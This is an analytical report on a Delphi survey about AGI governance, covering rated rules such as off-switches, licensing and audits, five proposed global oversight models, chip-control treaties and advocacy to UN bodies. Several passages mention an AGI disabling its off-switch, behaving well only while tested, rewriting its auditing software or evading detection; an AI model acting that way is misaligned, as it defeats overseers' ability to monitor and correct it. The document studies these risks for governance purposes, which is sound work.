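One participant said this kind of rule got high marks because the rules were clear and applied strictly to the AGI, and because building limits into a machine seemed more realistic than the earlier proposals for agencies and certificates. That probably explains much of the pattern, though compassion is also a property of the machine and was rated poorly. One person thought an AGI's compassion would leave room for manipulation and deceit, and another wanted measurable requirements instead.

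The two identity rules are nearly the same, yet their shares differ by 14 points. Perhaps participants cared more about an AGI posing as a person than about labels on its routine output, such as invoices. They may also have reacted to the wording, or different people may have answered the two questions. A gap this large between such similar rules is a good reason to be careful about interpreting smaller gaps elsewhere in the list.

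Some participants who wanted an off-switch were worried about using it. One warned that a sudden shutdown could be destructive, and that human error or an attacker might trigger it. This person suggested switching off individual modules instead of the whole AGI. In the Chilean case, that might mean stopping all negotiations while deliveries already on order go ahead. Another participant said an unexpected shutdown could be life-threatening in health services, and concluded that no AGI should be able to switch off itself or others. A third would let an AGI turn itself off unless it was running critical infrastructure.

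These comments are consistent with the 75% rule, which keeps humans in control of the switch. They also show that a regulator would have to decide what happens in the minutes after someone presses it, and none of the items covers that.

### Licensing and auditing

The items that make up the licensing chain did much worse. Only four of these 14 reach 50%.

| Item, shortened | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
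| Stringent security, secure infrastructure and vetting of personnel | 59% |
| Developer proves safety in the initial audit | 57% |
| Compliance with a potential UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Proof of alignment with agreed international principles, values and standards | 50% |
| Audit of training material for biases and shared human values | 49% |
| Unscheduled inspections and tests by authorised third parties | 47% |
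| UN certification of licensing procedures that include continuous audits | 44% |
| Random access to AGI code for the UN agency, with protection for intellectual property | 40% |
| Clear national liability laws for an AGI's actions | 40% |
| National licensing procedures ("trust label") | 39% |
| Independent monitoring of compliance by a body like the IPCC | 38% |
| Users keep a log, like a flight recorder | 33% |
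| UN governance software in all AGIs, updated like anti-virus software | 33% |
| Embedded software that connects AGIs and national governance systems for real-time audit | 29% |

Oddly, 57% of participants gave the highest rating to proof of safety before licensing, but only 39% gave it to licensing itself. A regulator that can't refuse a licence may be unable to stop a developer that fails the safety test. The words "trust label" in the licensing item may have confused people, since a label suggests a voluntary mark of quality, like an organic certificate, while a licence is normally compulsory. Some people who wanted strict licensing may therefore have rated the item lower.

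Others presumably opposed licensing altogether. One participant wrote that compulsory registration "just leads to clandestine systems" and proposed instead rewarding developers who agreed to monitoring with early access to the most advanced chips. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and recommends technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. Someone with that view could have given the safety proof a 10 and national licensing a 2.

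Results for continuous auditing varied across the four items that described it. Software that pauses a misbehaving AGI got 55%, certified procedures that include continuous audits 44%, UN software inside every AGI 33%, and a real-time connection to national governance systems 29%. Participants seem to have much preferred an automatic response to a fault over a permanent connection to the authorities. One participant thought real-time monitoring might be possible in a totalitarian country but would be very hard to introduce in a democracy.

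Glenn argues for continuous audits, but the embedded real-time audit, the proposal that follows most directly from his argument, has one of the three lowest shares on the list. He may still be right, and the invitation's incomplete definition of AGI may have lowered the rating.

### What the UN agency should do

The remaining nine items concern the agency's design and duties.

| Item, shortened | Rated 9 or 10 |
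|---|---|
| Ability to address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
| Management includes AGI experts and ethicists from the public and private sectors | 60% |
| Monitoring for early signs of artificial superintelligence | 59% |
| Agile enough to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI | 56% |
| Clear distinction between the governance of AGI and of narrow AI | 49% |
| Ability to govern both centralised and decentralised AGI systems | 47% |
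| Protocols for interactions between AGIs from different countries and companies | 39% |
| Power to intercept chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Learn from how the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance | 28% |

Participants rated aims higher than the means of achieving them. Two-thirds gave the highest rating to deterring arms races, but only 38% gave it to intercepting chips, one of the few items that would give the agency a way to deter them. One participant objected that the UN doesn't control the supply of chips or electricity and would need far greater police powers to do so. Another expected a black market in chips.

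In the comments on monitoring superintelligence, one participant warned that it might emerge by stealth and evade detection until it was working. Another agreed and replied that this was why someone should look for early indicators. That reasoning holds only if the indicators appear before the AGI has learned to hide them.

### Privacy, impartial auditors and proof

The published comments have no dates and mostly no names, so readers usually cannot tell who was answering whom. But participants answered several of the main objections to the licensing chain.

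One participant responded to the fear that users' logs would violate privacy by pointing out that plane crashes were much harder to explain before flight recorders existed. A log could similarly reveal an intrusion or why an AGI exceeded its approved limits. The comparison works better for the AGI's own actions than for its users' requests, because pilots know that the recorder covers only their work, while a hospital's log might contain patients' diagnoses. Another participant liked the logs but thought they would be nearly impossible to enforce unless the AGI operated somewhere public.

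The participant who asked for "a truly impartial judge" rated safety and international standards highly but continuous audits only average. Another suggested leaving audits to countries that aren't directly involved in AI. These countries have no AI companies to protect, but they may also have few people who can find a well-hidden fault. A third participant, worried about criminals, wanted the people who operate AI systems to have high pay, secure jobs and protection for their families. The same precautions would help auditors, but they wouldn't address the cultural biases that another participant expected regulators to bring.

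Alignment is the hardest thing to audit. One participant observed that people cannot prove even each other's alignment, so it was hard to see what would count as proof for an AGI. Another argued that nobody can tell from outside what an idea means inside a mind, natural or artificial, so auditors can judge only actions. If so, the 50% item on proof of alignment is impossible to meet.

Two replies were useful. In one, the participant who found "safety" too vague proposed formal proofs that an AGI would not cross a few red lines. Proving that an AGI can't copy itself might be achievable because it is a far narrower task than proving that it shares human values. The other reply was modelled on the regulation of medicines, in which the producer tests a drug and reports the results, the regulator permits its sale under strict conditions, and agencies watch for unwanted effects and can revoke the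 licence.

The medical model seems the better one for a licensing agency because it doesn't require certainty before approval. Its weakness is that an AGI, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends. If so, checks after release would matter more than the test that 57% of raters favoured.

One participant noted that training data would be hard to inspect because a dataset may contain trillions of tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from) and companies would fear leaks. This participant recommended that inspectors check the AGI's output instead.

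### What a 7 can mean

The comments also show that participants used the scale differently. One liked the idea of governance software but gave it "a 7 because I don't think it is realistic to accomplish". Another thought it unrealistic to expect an AGI to know how people should act, but still gave that a 7 as something to strive for. The same person gave monitoring superintelligence a 10, partly to make further discussion more likely.

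So the marks reflect how desirable and how feasible participants thought a rule was and, at least once, a wish to influence the result. Without averages or a measure of spread, readers can't tell whether an item with a low share was unpopular or just seemed difficult.

The Millennium Project reported between 179 and 190 ratings for each of the five governance models, which gives a better idea of how many people rated each item. If every rating counted as one of the study's 2,109 answers, the other items would have averaged at most 29 raters each, which is hard to believe when six times as many people rated the models. The larger estimate of roughly 170 to 200 respondents for each group of items is therefore more likely, though some respondents may have skipped individual items.

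A survey from the same year shows what readers could learn from the missing figures. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do. Fifty-one replied, about half of whom worked at such laboratories, whose staff were almost absent from the Millennium Project's panel. Stuart Russell took part in both studies.

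Schuett and colleagues published the share of respondents who chose each answer for every statement. 57% strongly agreed that laboratories should not release powerful models as open source unless they can show that doing so is safe, and 45% strongly agreed that laboratories should check customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models. However, 14% disagreed with the open-source rule, while nobody disagreed with the identity checks, which also had the higher average score. Ranking the two by strong agreement alone would therefore mislead anyone looking for a rule that most people can accept.

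Some of the statements have rough counterparts in the Millennium Project's list.

| Subject | Phase 2 item, rated 9 or 10 | Statement in Schuett and colleagues | Strongly agreed | Agreed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Proof of safety, 57% | Risk assessment before deployment | 92% | 98% |
| Outside scrutiny | Surprise inspections, 47% | Third-party audits of models | 84% | 98% |
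| Checks after release | Embedded real-time audit, 29% | Continual evaluation for dangerous capabilities | 78% | 97% |
| Role of the state | National licensing, 39% | Registration of large training runs with a state body | 37% | 78% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the scales and the proposals differ. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and only 4.5% of all ratings in their survey expressed disagreement. It is easier to agree that a company should hire an auditor than that a UN agency should have access to its code. But the last row is encouraging for supporters of licensing. Only 37% strongly agreed with registration, about the same as the 39% for licensing, but 78% agreed at least somewhat and 10% disagreed. National licensing could have had equally broad support, or it could have split the panel.

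The difference on checks after release is the most informative. Nearly all the experts who answered that question wanted laboratories to keep testing their models, so the low share for embedded audit is weak evidence of opposition to continuous checking in general. The Millennium Project's panel was unenthusiastic about one particular method, software inside the AGI with a connection to governments.

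### Would any of this count as consensus?

The Millennium Project set no threshold for agreement. Medical researchers usually set one, because doctors may treat patients according to a panel's verdict. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. The usual thresholds were 70%, 75% and 80%, with a median of 75%.

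Four of the 41 items would pass a 70% threshold: the off-switch rule, identification as AI, the ban on unauthorised changes and the ability to turn an AGI off. No licensing or audit item comes close to 70%. Only the off-switch rule would pass at 75%, and no item would pass at 80%.

This comparison is harsh because most medical studies count more of the scale as agreement. The trial on newborn babies counted the top three points out of nine, while the Millennium Project counted only the top two out of ten. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that compared three scale lengths. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the researchers counted a different number of points on each. If the Millennium Project had counted ratings of 7 or higher, many more items might have passed, including some on auditing.

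The wording may also have mattered. The same review mentions evidence that longer and more abstract statements lead to more moderate ratings. A moderate rating barely affects the average, but it lowers the share of participants who gave the top rating. The item on certified procedures with continuous audits has 25 words, compared with ten in "An AGI must identify as AI, never as a person".

Organisers can avoid such arguments by choosing a threshold before they see any answers. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* describes one review in which 88.9% of authors had done this, and three others in which fewer than half had. In a policy Delphi, where disagreement is a legitimate result, a full table of ratings is more important than a threshold.

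### The executive summary

The Millennium Project turned the items into 38 recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. Its summary gives percentages for the five governance models but not for the rules, so readers can't tell which rules were most or least popular with the panel. The recommendations include 31 of the 41 items in some form and omit the other ten. Between 38% and 74% of participants gave each of the included items the top rating.

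| Item | Rated 9 or 10 | In the executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot disable the off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% | Only a weaker rule about power switches, with an exception for "some predetermined procedure" |
| People and automatic systems can turn it off | 70% | Missing |
| Proof of automatic shutdown | 65% | Missing |
| Clear distinction between governance of AGI and of narrow AI | 49% | Missing from the recommendations |
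| Independent monitoring by a body like the IPCC | 38% | Missing |
| Users keep a log | 33% | Recommended twice, to governments and to users |
| UN software in all AGIs | 33% | Recommended for consideration |
| Embedded real-time audit | 29% | Recommended to developers |
| Self-reflection and compassion | 29% | Recommended to developers |
| Learn from the weapons treaties | 28% | First in the list for the UN |

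The summary keeps all five items with a share of a third or less but omits two of the four most popular shutdown rules. It also drops the ban on preventing human intervention from the most popular rule of all. As a result, it includes advice to give AGIs compassion but no requirement that people be able to turn them off.

This looks like careless editing rather than an attempt to play down shutdown, since the recommendations include software that pauses an AGI after an unexpected action. The editors were combining overlapping items and may have thought that this software and the power-switch rule covered the rest. They don't, because the software is no help when people see a fault that it has missed.

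The project could reasonably include unpopular rules, since it described them as "potential" regulations to consider, and a proposal that 29% rate very highly may be better than one that 70% like. But it listed them under the heading "recommendations" in a report on a survey, so many readers will assume that the panel recommended them. Printing each percentage next to its rule, as the project did for the models, would have prevented that.

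### Auditing and licensing at the end of 2026

Outside auditing has since advanced much further than licensing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord has four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

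The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes a meeting between the Trump administration's AI task force and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

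These commitments are closer to what laboratory experts supported in the 2023 survey than to the Millennium Project's chain. The practices that most of those experts supported included third-party audits, internal audit teams and board risk committees. At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading laboratories had internal audit teams or board risk committees.

The accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors, so it doesn't resolve one participant's question about who could judge impartially. Embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company, might partly solve this. They could follow a model between releases, as Glenn wanted from continuous auditing, without relying on auditing software inside the AGI that it could rewrite. But they would still depend on the company for access, and after a few years of working with its engineers they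 might become too friendly with them to report a problem.

The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) urged people to write to their parliamentary leaders asking them to begin work on national licensing, which was still only a proposal. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Glenn admitted that licensing systems and a UN agency might take years to set up. The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise by ignoring its auditor's findings doesn't lose a licence.

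## How participants rated a UN agency and four other global models

The last part of the survey asked who should enforce rules for AGI. Participants rated how effective each of five global models would be, from very high to very low, and could then describe their own. No clear majority favored any of the five. The most popular was a TransInstitution working with narrow AI systems. 90 people rated its effectiveness high or very high, and 89 rated it 50/50 or lower.

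The table shows how many people chose each rating, based on the Millennium Project's published counts. In the mean, a very high rating counts as five points and a very low rating as one.

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | High or very high | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AI systems | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 50.3% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI Agency sharing work with other bodies | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 46.2% | 3.29 |
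| Decentralised emergence | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 44.9% | 3.26 |
| Most powerful chips in supervised centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 41.7% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with ANI and AGI divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 41.1% | 3.16 |

The project's own figures for the top two models are 51% and 47%. It seems to have rounded the shares for "high" and "very high" before adding them, which made both totals slightly too large.

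The last two models change places when ranked by the mean, which takes all the ratings into account. About 36% of raters gave the chip centres a low or very low rating, compared with 26% for the agency with two divisions. The mean assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, but people may not have used it that way. The median is "high" for the TransInstitution and "50/50" for the other four, but all five would have been "50/50" if one person had lowered their rating of the TransInstitution from "high" to "50/50".

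### How much the ranking means

The gap between the highest and lowest models is only 9 points. In a random sample of 180 people, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The participants weren't a random sample, so nobody can calculate how far a wider group's opinion might differ from theirs.

The same people probably rated several of the models, so a proper test of the differences between models needs each person's ratings, which the project hasn't published. Suppose 180 people rate models A and B, and A gets nine more high ratings than B. That lead is unlikely to be chance if nine people rate only A high and nobody rates only B high, but it could easily be chance if 60 rate only A high and 51 rate only B high.

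Those ratings would also show whether the panel was divided into camps. The UN AGI Agency got a high or very high rating from 85 people and decentralised emergence from 84. These could be nearly the same people, who were optimistic about everything, or two groups with no members in common.

The project's executive summary describes something like the second case. It reports that most of the panel wanted governance to be both global and national, involving businesses, academics and NGOs, while "some" preferred a decentralised system with less regulation. Participants were not asked whether they agreed with this, and 45% is a large share to describe as "some".

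### Narrow AI systems as inspectors

In the top-rated model, governments, companies, universities and other members would make decisions together. Each narrow AI system would handle one function or requirement, such as watching for unauthorised changes to an AGI's code, and report to the joint body and to national agencies. The national agencies would presumably enforce the rules, since the joint body, as described in the question, has no power to punish anyone.

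Supporters mostly thought the model was realistic. One expected the world to end up with something like it, but said UN and national leaders would need a lot of education first. Another imagined a three-dimensional grid of AI functions, areas of operation and stakeholders, and called it "complex, but doable".

A participant who liked using narrow AI still wondered which humans could follow millions of AGI developments and exchanges, and compared the task to making one person responsible for all the world's air traffic. The same participant thought that setting up the joint body might be harder than building the technology. Glenn had also expected this, because a TransInstitution is a new kind of organisation. The companies would help write the rules for their own products, and the survey didn't specify what would happen if they wanted to license an AGI and the governments didn't.

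Another participant doubted that narrow AI could do the job at all. It might supply well-defined performance indicators, but deciding whether an AGI had broken a rule could require judging whether it had violated an ethical principle. In the Chilean hospital example, a narrow system could use the rival hospital's records to check the AGI's claim that the hospital had cancelled its orders. It would have more trouble with a message that was accurate but misleading. This participant still preferred the model to "the other two", presumably the UN agency and the chip centres, the subjects of the previous two questions.

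One participant wanted AGIs to police one another. Regulators would limit how much wealth, property and speech any AGI could have, give every AGI basic ethical goals that take priority over its owner's, and let millions of them do the monitoring. This avoids relying on a narrow system to understand a much more capable one. But if their ethical goals all contained the same mistake, the AGIs would probably all miss the same violations.

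### A UN agency with partners or with divisions

In the second-ranked model, a UN AGI Agency would be in charge but would leave some functions to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The survey didn't specify which functions, but the ITU might set technical standards, the WTO might settle disputes over trade in certified systems, and the UNDP might help poorer countries set up licensing offices. The new agency couldn't give the WTO orders, because the WTO isn't part of the UN and its members normally decide by consensus.

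One participant argued that governments would trust this arrangement more than any alternative, including a multi-stakeholder body. That's plausible, since governments already belong to these organisations and know how to defend their interests there. Another participant admitted that the organisations were bureaucratic but hoped they could create binding rules for both public and private bodies.

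Bureaucracy was also the main complaint. Participants called existing institutions "dangerously slow", thought they had too many different goals, and expected politics to prevent them from adapting in time. As a partial remedy, one suggested agreeing in advance on what happens when members disagree and limiting how long they can take to decide. Others would give the job to a new body of experts and futurists, or to a worldwide group of universities. The universities might well know more about AGI than a UN department, but no government would have to obey them.

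The two-division model also leaves decisions to a UN agency and adds no provisions for enforcement. Its narrow-AI division would also be responsible for the most advanced AI models of the day. The best argument for this arrangement came from a participant who saw narrow AI as a tool and AGI as more like a person. This participant wrote that governments can legislate about tools but should consult people and reach agreements with them.

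Most of the other comments were about the border between the divisions. If a company's most advanced model gradually learned to rewrite its own code, the narrow-AI division, which knew the model and the company, would at some point have to hand both over to colleagues who had never inspected them, perhaps just as the model became dangerous. Participants expected the definitions to keep changing and the divisions to argue over new cases. One saw neither benefit nor great harm in the separation, which may explain why a third of raters chose "50/50", the highest share for any governance model.

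### An AGI that nobody owns

Under decentralised emergence, developers would each choose what to build and connect, an AGI might emerge from their combined work, and nobody would have the authority to stop it. Three participants wrote that this would happen anyway, and another called it "highly possible", so some of the 84 favourable ratings may be forecasts rather than endorsements.

The participant who made the strongest comment in favour argued that technology moves faster than regulators and usually gets around them. If large models are open, the participant said, everyone can see how they are developed, people can quickly create defences against harmful uses, and power is less likely to end up with one company or country. The participant wanted governments to regulate applications instead of the technology. For example, a medicines regulator would judge any AGI that prescribed drugs,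 whoever had built it.

Another participant was "very uneasy" about what would happen when open AGIs had to compete with corporate and military ones. Many free and trustworthy AGIs would have little power, while others would have enormous resources behind them. This seriously weakens the case for an open network, which can't prevent a concentration of power if it has only a small share of the world's computing capacity.

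A third objection was that "no ownership means no accountability". If an AGI assembled from 500 developers' programs emptied a bank's accounts, the bank would struggle to work out whom to sue, and a court would have nobody it could order to shut the AGI down.

### Chips under international supervision

The chip-centre model has the clearest enforcement method, since the centres' international supervisors could presumably refuse to run a dangerous program. The survey didn't specify who would appoint them.

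The meaning of the treaty's "symmetric access rights" is also unclear. If 190 countries received equal shares, the United States would get about half a percent of the computing time, and Iceland would get as much as India. If each country's share depended on the size of its economy or the number of chips it had contributed, the strongest countries would keep their advantage.

One participant thought the centres would provide a kind of guarantee but feared they would also give a few companies a monopoly. The longest comment listed several practical problems. Companies develop advanced AI for profit and governments develop it to gain an edge over their rivals, so both would be giving up what they had paid for. The centres would also attract hackers, and the UN would need the best cybersecurity in the world. Another participant worried that the host country's laws, such as the USA PATRIOT Act,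 might force a centre to provide access.

Other participants thought the plan would fail to control those it was meant to restrain, because countries outside the treaty could build an unregulated AGI. One participant argued that anyone with a high-end gaming computer could already develop AI and would eventually be able to develop AGI, so the treaty would fail unless governments severely restricted computer ownership.

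### The chip treaties of 2025 and 2026

The closest later proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is a complete draft treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. It answers many of the questions the survey left open, though supporters of equal access may disagree with its answers.

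| | Survey model | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Effective governance of AGI | No superintelligence until it is safe to build |
| Chips covered | "The most powerful", undefined | Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Location | A limited number of centres | Declared, monitored facilities in each member country |
| Who decides | Not specified | At first the United States and China, each with a veto |
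| Access | Symmetric for all members | Members only, for permitted uses |
| Enforcement | International supervision | Inspections, export controls and sanctions, with stronger measures if these fail |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the limit by working out how much training a small cluster could do. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which their treaty requires approval for a training run. The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same chips a hundred times as long, or about two years. Small clusters would therefore be of little use for illegal training unless someone connected them, so they can stay outside the monitored facilities.

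Members would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities. A German university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would then need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Members' rights would be far from equal, but Scher and colleagues think no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and neither would trust the other's word.

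Keeping the chips in each country makes the treaty easier to accept than keeping them in a few international centres would. It also makes cheating easier in one respect, because a government that decides to withdraw already has the chips on its territory. Scher and colleagues admit that such a country might move quickly and give the others little time to respond. They rely on strong verification and a credible threat to disable the country's facilities.

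They also take the gaming-computer objection seriously. By their figures, the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year, so ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. They would therefore restrict research into better AI methods as well, a major extra burden that wasn't part of the model participants rated. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

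*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through hardware. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only the treaty by Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities. Four set a maximum size for training runs, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so even people who favour controlling hardware disagree widely about what to ban.

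New chips are fairly easy to track because a few companies make the essential parts and machines. Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its unusually large cooling equipment. A centre with 1,000 needs cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital, and 100 fit into an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. If someone is, inspectors can't rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

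If a dangerous system needed 10,000 chips today and the requirement fell to a third each year, it would need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites would probably miss the building that housed them. An early agreement would therefore be much easier to verify than a late one. Chips that could monitor their own use might help, since governments could then leave them where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware-level control as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

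### Could the UN enforce anything?

The panel disagreed most openly about whether a UN agency should have the power to enforce its rules. One participant wanted an agency that made declarations and relied on the goodwill of governments. Another thought persuasion and a culture of good use would achieve more than coercion in sovereign countries. Others wanted sanctions tougher than those for nuclear weapons, or an international court that could impose penalties and award compensation. One argued that trade blocs and military alliances had far more influence over AI research than individual countries did.

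Sceptics of a UN agency said the UN had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or the laying of land mines, and could not make countries keep their promises to cut greenhouse gases. They saw no reason to expect it to do better with AGI.

These cases failed for different reasons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so it doesn't bind them. Almost every country joined the Paris climate agreement, but each sets its own target and no UN body can punish one that misses it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and a system of inspections, but Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and that North Korea did so after leaving. An AGI treaty could have any of these problems, and solving one wouldn't solve the others.

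Still, the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been. Countries declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed. But the nuclear treaty's record wouldn't satisfy anyone who believes, like the retired OECD specialist in Phase 1, that a single failure could be fatal.

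A participant who called international control "historically ineffective" added that AGI would be harder to inspect than weapons. Hogenhout had made a similar point in Phase 1. The chips would be easier to inspect than AGI itself, at least while AGI needs a large data centre. This is the main reason to take the chip treaties seriously despite the low rating for chip centres.

According to the Millennium Project's summary, most participants recognised a common existential threat and concluded that global governance would be necessary, with enforcement, licensing and audits at the national level. The survey did not ask about this either. National enforcement can work against a company that breaks its own country's law, but not when the government is running the project. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research and concluded that no UN agency would be effective.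 Koopmanschap and Barten also do not say how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### The models participants proposed

The question asking participants for their own model drew nearly 40 comments. Many suggest copying a system that already works in another industry, and nobody rated them.

The most detailed suggestion came from a participant who admired aviation regulation. Each country has its own rules, inspections and penalties, and the UN coordinates them. Regulators test pilots at least once a year, license mechanics, approve parts and carry out spot checks. This system resembles the survey's own licensing chain but also covers the people who operate the technology. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and a country can refuse to let it in. That advantage would be difficult to reproduce for an AGI, which could serve customers abroad without leaving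 its data centre, although other governments could still ban companies from using it.

Another participant considered medicines the only case in which the governance of technology "works". Besides using tests and revocable licences, this model divides responsibility between the producer and the user, including for harm to third parties. The UN monitors and reports through the World Health Organization. A supporter of the same organisation liked that regions and countries could add their own standards to the international ones.

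Other participants preferred a body like ISO, which sets international technical standards. An AGI that met the standard would receive a mark of approval, which investors, company boards and governments would insist on. This system could start without a treaty, and companies would have a commercial reason to join. It would have little influence on a developer that didn't need investors or customers, such as an army or a criminal group.

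One proposal relied on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only when a lower one can't do the job. The UN agency would support citizens, civil society and governments, and would intervene only where they were unable to regulate themselves. The proposal's author probably intended a weak agency, but the same principle could justify a rather powerful one. If an AGI built in one country could endanger all the others, no country could prevent that alone.

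Several people were more concerned with how an agency would make decisions. Two proposed almost the same structure, a governing board with separate advisory councils for technical experts and industry. Another wanted majority voting, no vetoes, and an expiry date on every rule. Expiry dates make sense for a technology that changes this fast. Majority voting would be fairer than a council of two, but the United States and China are unlikely to join an agency that could outvote them on their most valuable technology.

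A few participants rejected the whole exercise. One trusted private competition more than public regulation and asked who would regulate the regulators. Another thought no global model could work until AGI was a mature technology with well-understood dangers, and that until then governments could only track it and try out certification. Waiting would probably produce better rules, but AGI would exist before there were rules for it, which is what the Millennium Project set out to prevent.

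## How the results were taken to UN bodies

Glenn's first submission to the UN was the paper with the 13 questions, which he sent to the consultation on the Global Digital Compact. He sent it before the survey opened, so it contained no Delphi results. After the Phase 2 results came out in April 2024, he and the Millennium Project turned to the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

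| Date | What they presented | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Glenn's paper on AGI | The Global Digital Compact consultation | Governments agreed the Compact in September 2024 |
| 9 September 2024 | An open letter with 230 signatures | Philémon Yang, incoming president of the General Assembly | Glenn was still asking for the special session in May 2026 |
| Around 1 November 2024 | A talk by Glenn | The Council of Presidents, in Seoul | The Council decided to form an expert panel |
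| 8–9 April 2025 | The panel's interim report | The Council, in Bratislava | The Council asked the panel to finish it |
| May 2025 | The final report | Yang | The project expected official briefings within months |
| September 2025 | The report's recommendations | The Council and Yang's successor, Annalena Baerbock | Glenn was still arranging to brief UN members |
| May 2026 | Glenn's review of the recommendations | The Council | A list of next steps to discuss |

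### A letter to the Assembly's president

The Millennium Project sent the open letter with the World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation, asking Yang to convene a special session on AGI. According to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), the session would create a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and one on AGI. The convention could then lead to a specialised agency for all kinds of AI.

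Under the UN Charter, the Security Council or a majority of members (at least 97 governments) must request such a session. Yang couldn't have called one himself, but he could have raised the idea with them, and the letter might have given him a reason to.

The announcement of the letter calls the Delphi a "recent international study" and says participants thought a system of many stakeholders, part human and part AI, was the most likely to keep AI in line with human rights and well-being. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* repeated this. This model, the TransInstitution with narrow AI systems, did come first, but the announcement omits that only about half of its raters expected it to be highly effective.

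The letter doesn't call for that model either. It calls for a convention in two parts and a single agency, which is closest to the UN agency with two divisions, the model with the smallest share of high ratings of all five. The survey results don't support this choice, but there may be other good reasons for it, since governments have created many UN agencies and never a TransInstitution.

### The Council of Presidents

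The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) consists of Yang's predecessors as General Assembly president. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2 blog, 2025) dates the Council to 1992 and compares it to the House of Lords, the British chamber where many retired politicians sit. The comparison overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can amend and delay laws, while the Council can only advise.

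Nine former presidents of the UN General Assembly met in Seoul in autumn 2024 as the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA). Han Seung-soo, a former South Korean prime minister, chaired the meeting. The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024) reports that the meeting dealt mainly with the wars in Gaza, Lebanon, Ukraine and Sudan. The Council also decided to form a committee of experts to propose a global framework for regulating AI.

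In *Mini Trip Report Korea*, Glenn (2024) adds that the Council had invited him to speak about the UN's role in the transition to AGI, and that he had agreed to help shape a statement for the Assembly's president. He expected the statement to lead to a special session, which the open letter had requested seven weeks earlier.

A record fourteen former presidents came to the next meeting, in Bratislava. The final draft of UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) is a long text with one paragraph on AGI. It also covers several wars, the choice of the next Secretary-General, youth fellowships and climate change. In the AGI paragraph, the Council welcomed the interim report, asked the panel to finish its work, and wanted Han to send the result to the Assembly's president "for consideration and further action". The Council did not adopt any of the panel's proposals.

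The draft also includes a request for the Assembly to make the Council a Permanent Observer, a status the Council did not yet have, which lets an organisation follow the Assembly's work without voting. To get the UN to set up an observatory for AGI, the former presidents would have to persuade a government to propose a resolution. The resolution would need enough support to pass, and the Assembly would have to find the money.

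Two Indian news sites wrongly attributed the warning to the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* does so in its opening, and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* says the UN issued "a cautionary statement". Both articles name the Council further down, but few readers would know that it can't speak for the UN.

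Nine experts wrote a report for a group of former officials, who passed it on. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) calls the group "the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly", which makes it easier to mistake the group for an official UN body.

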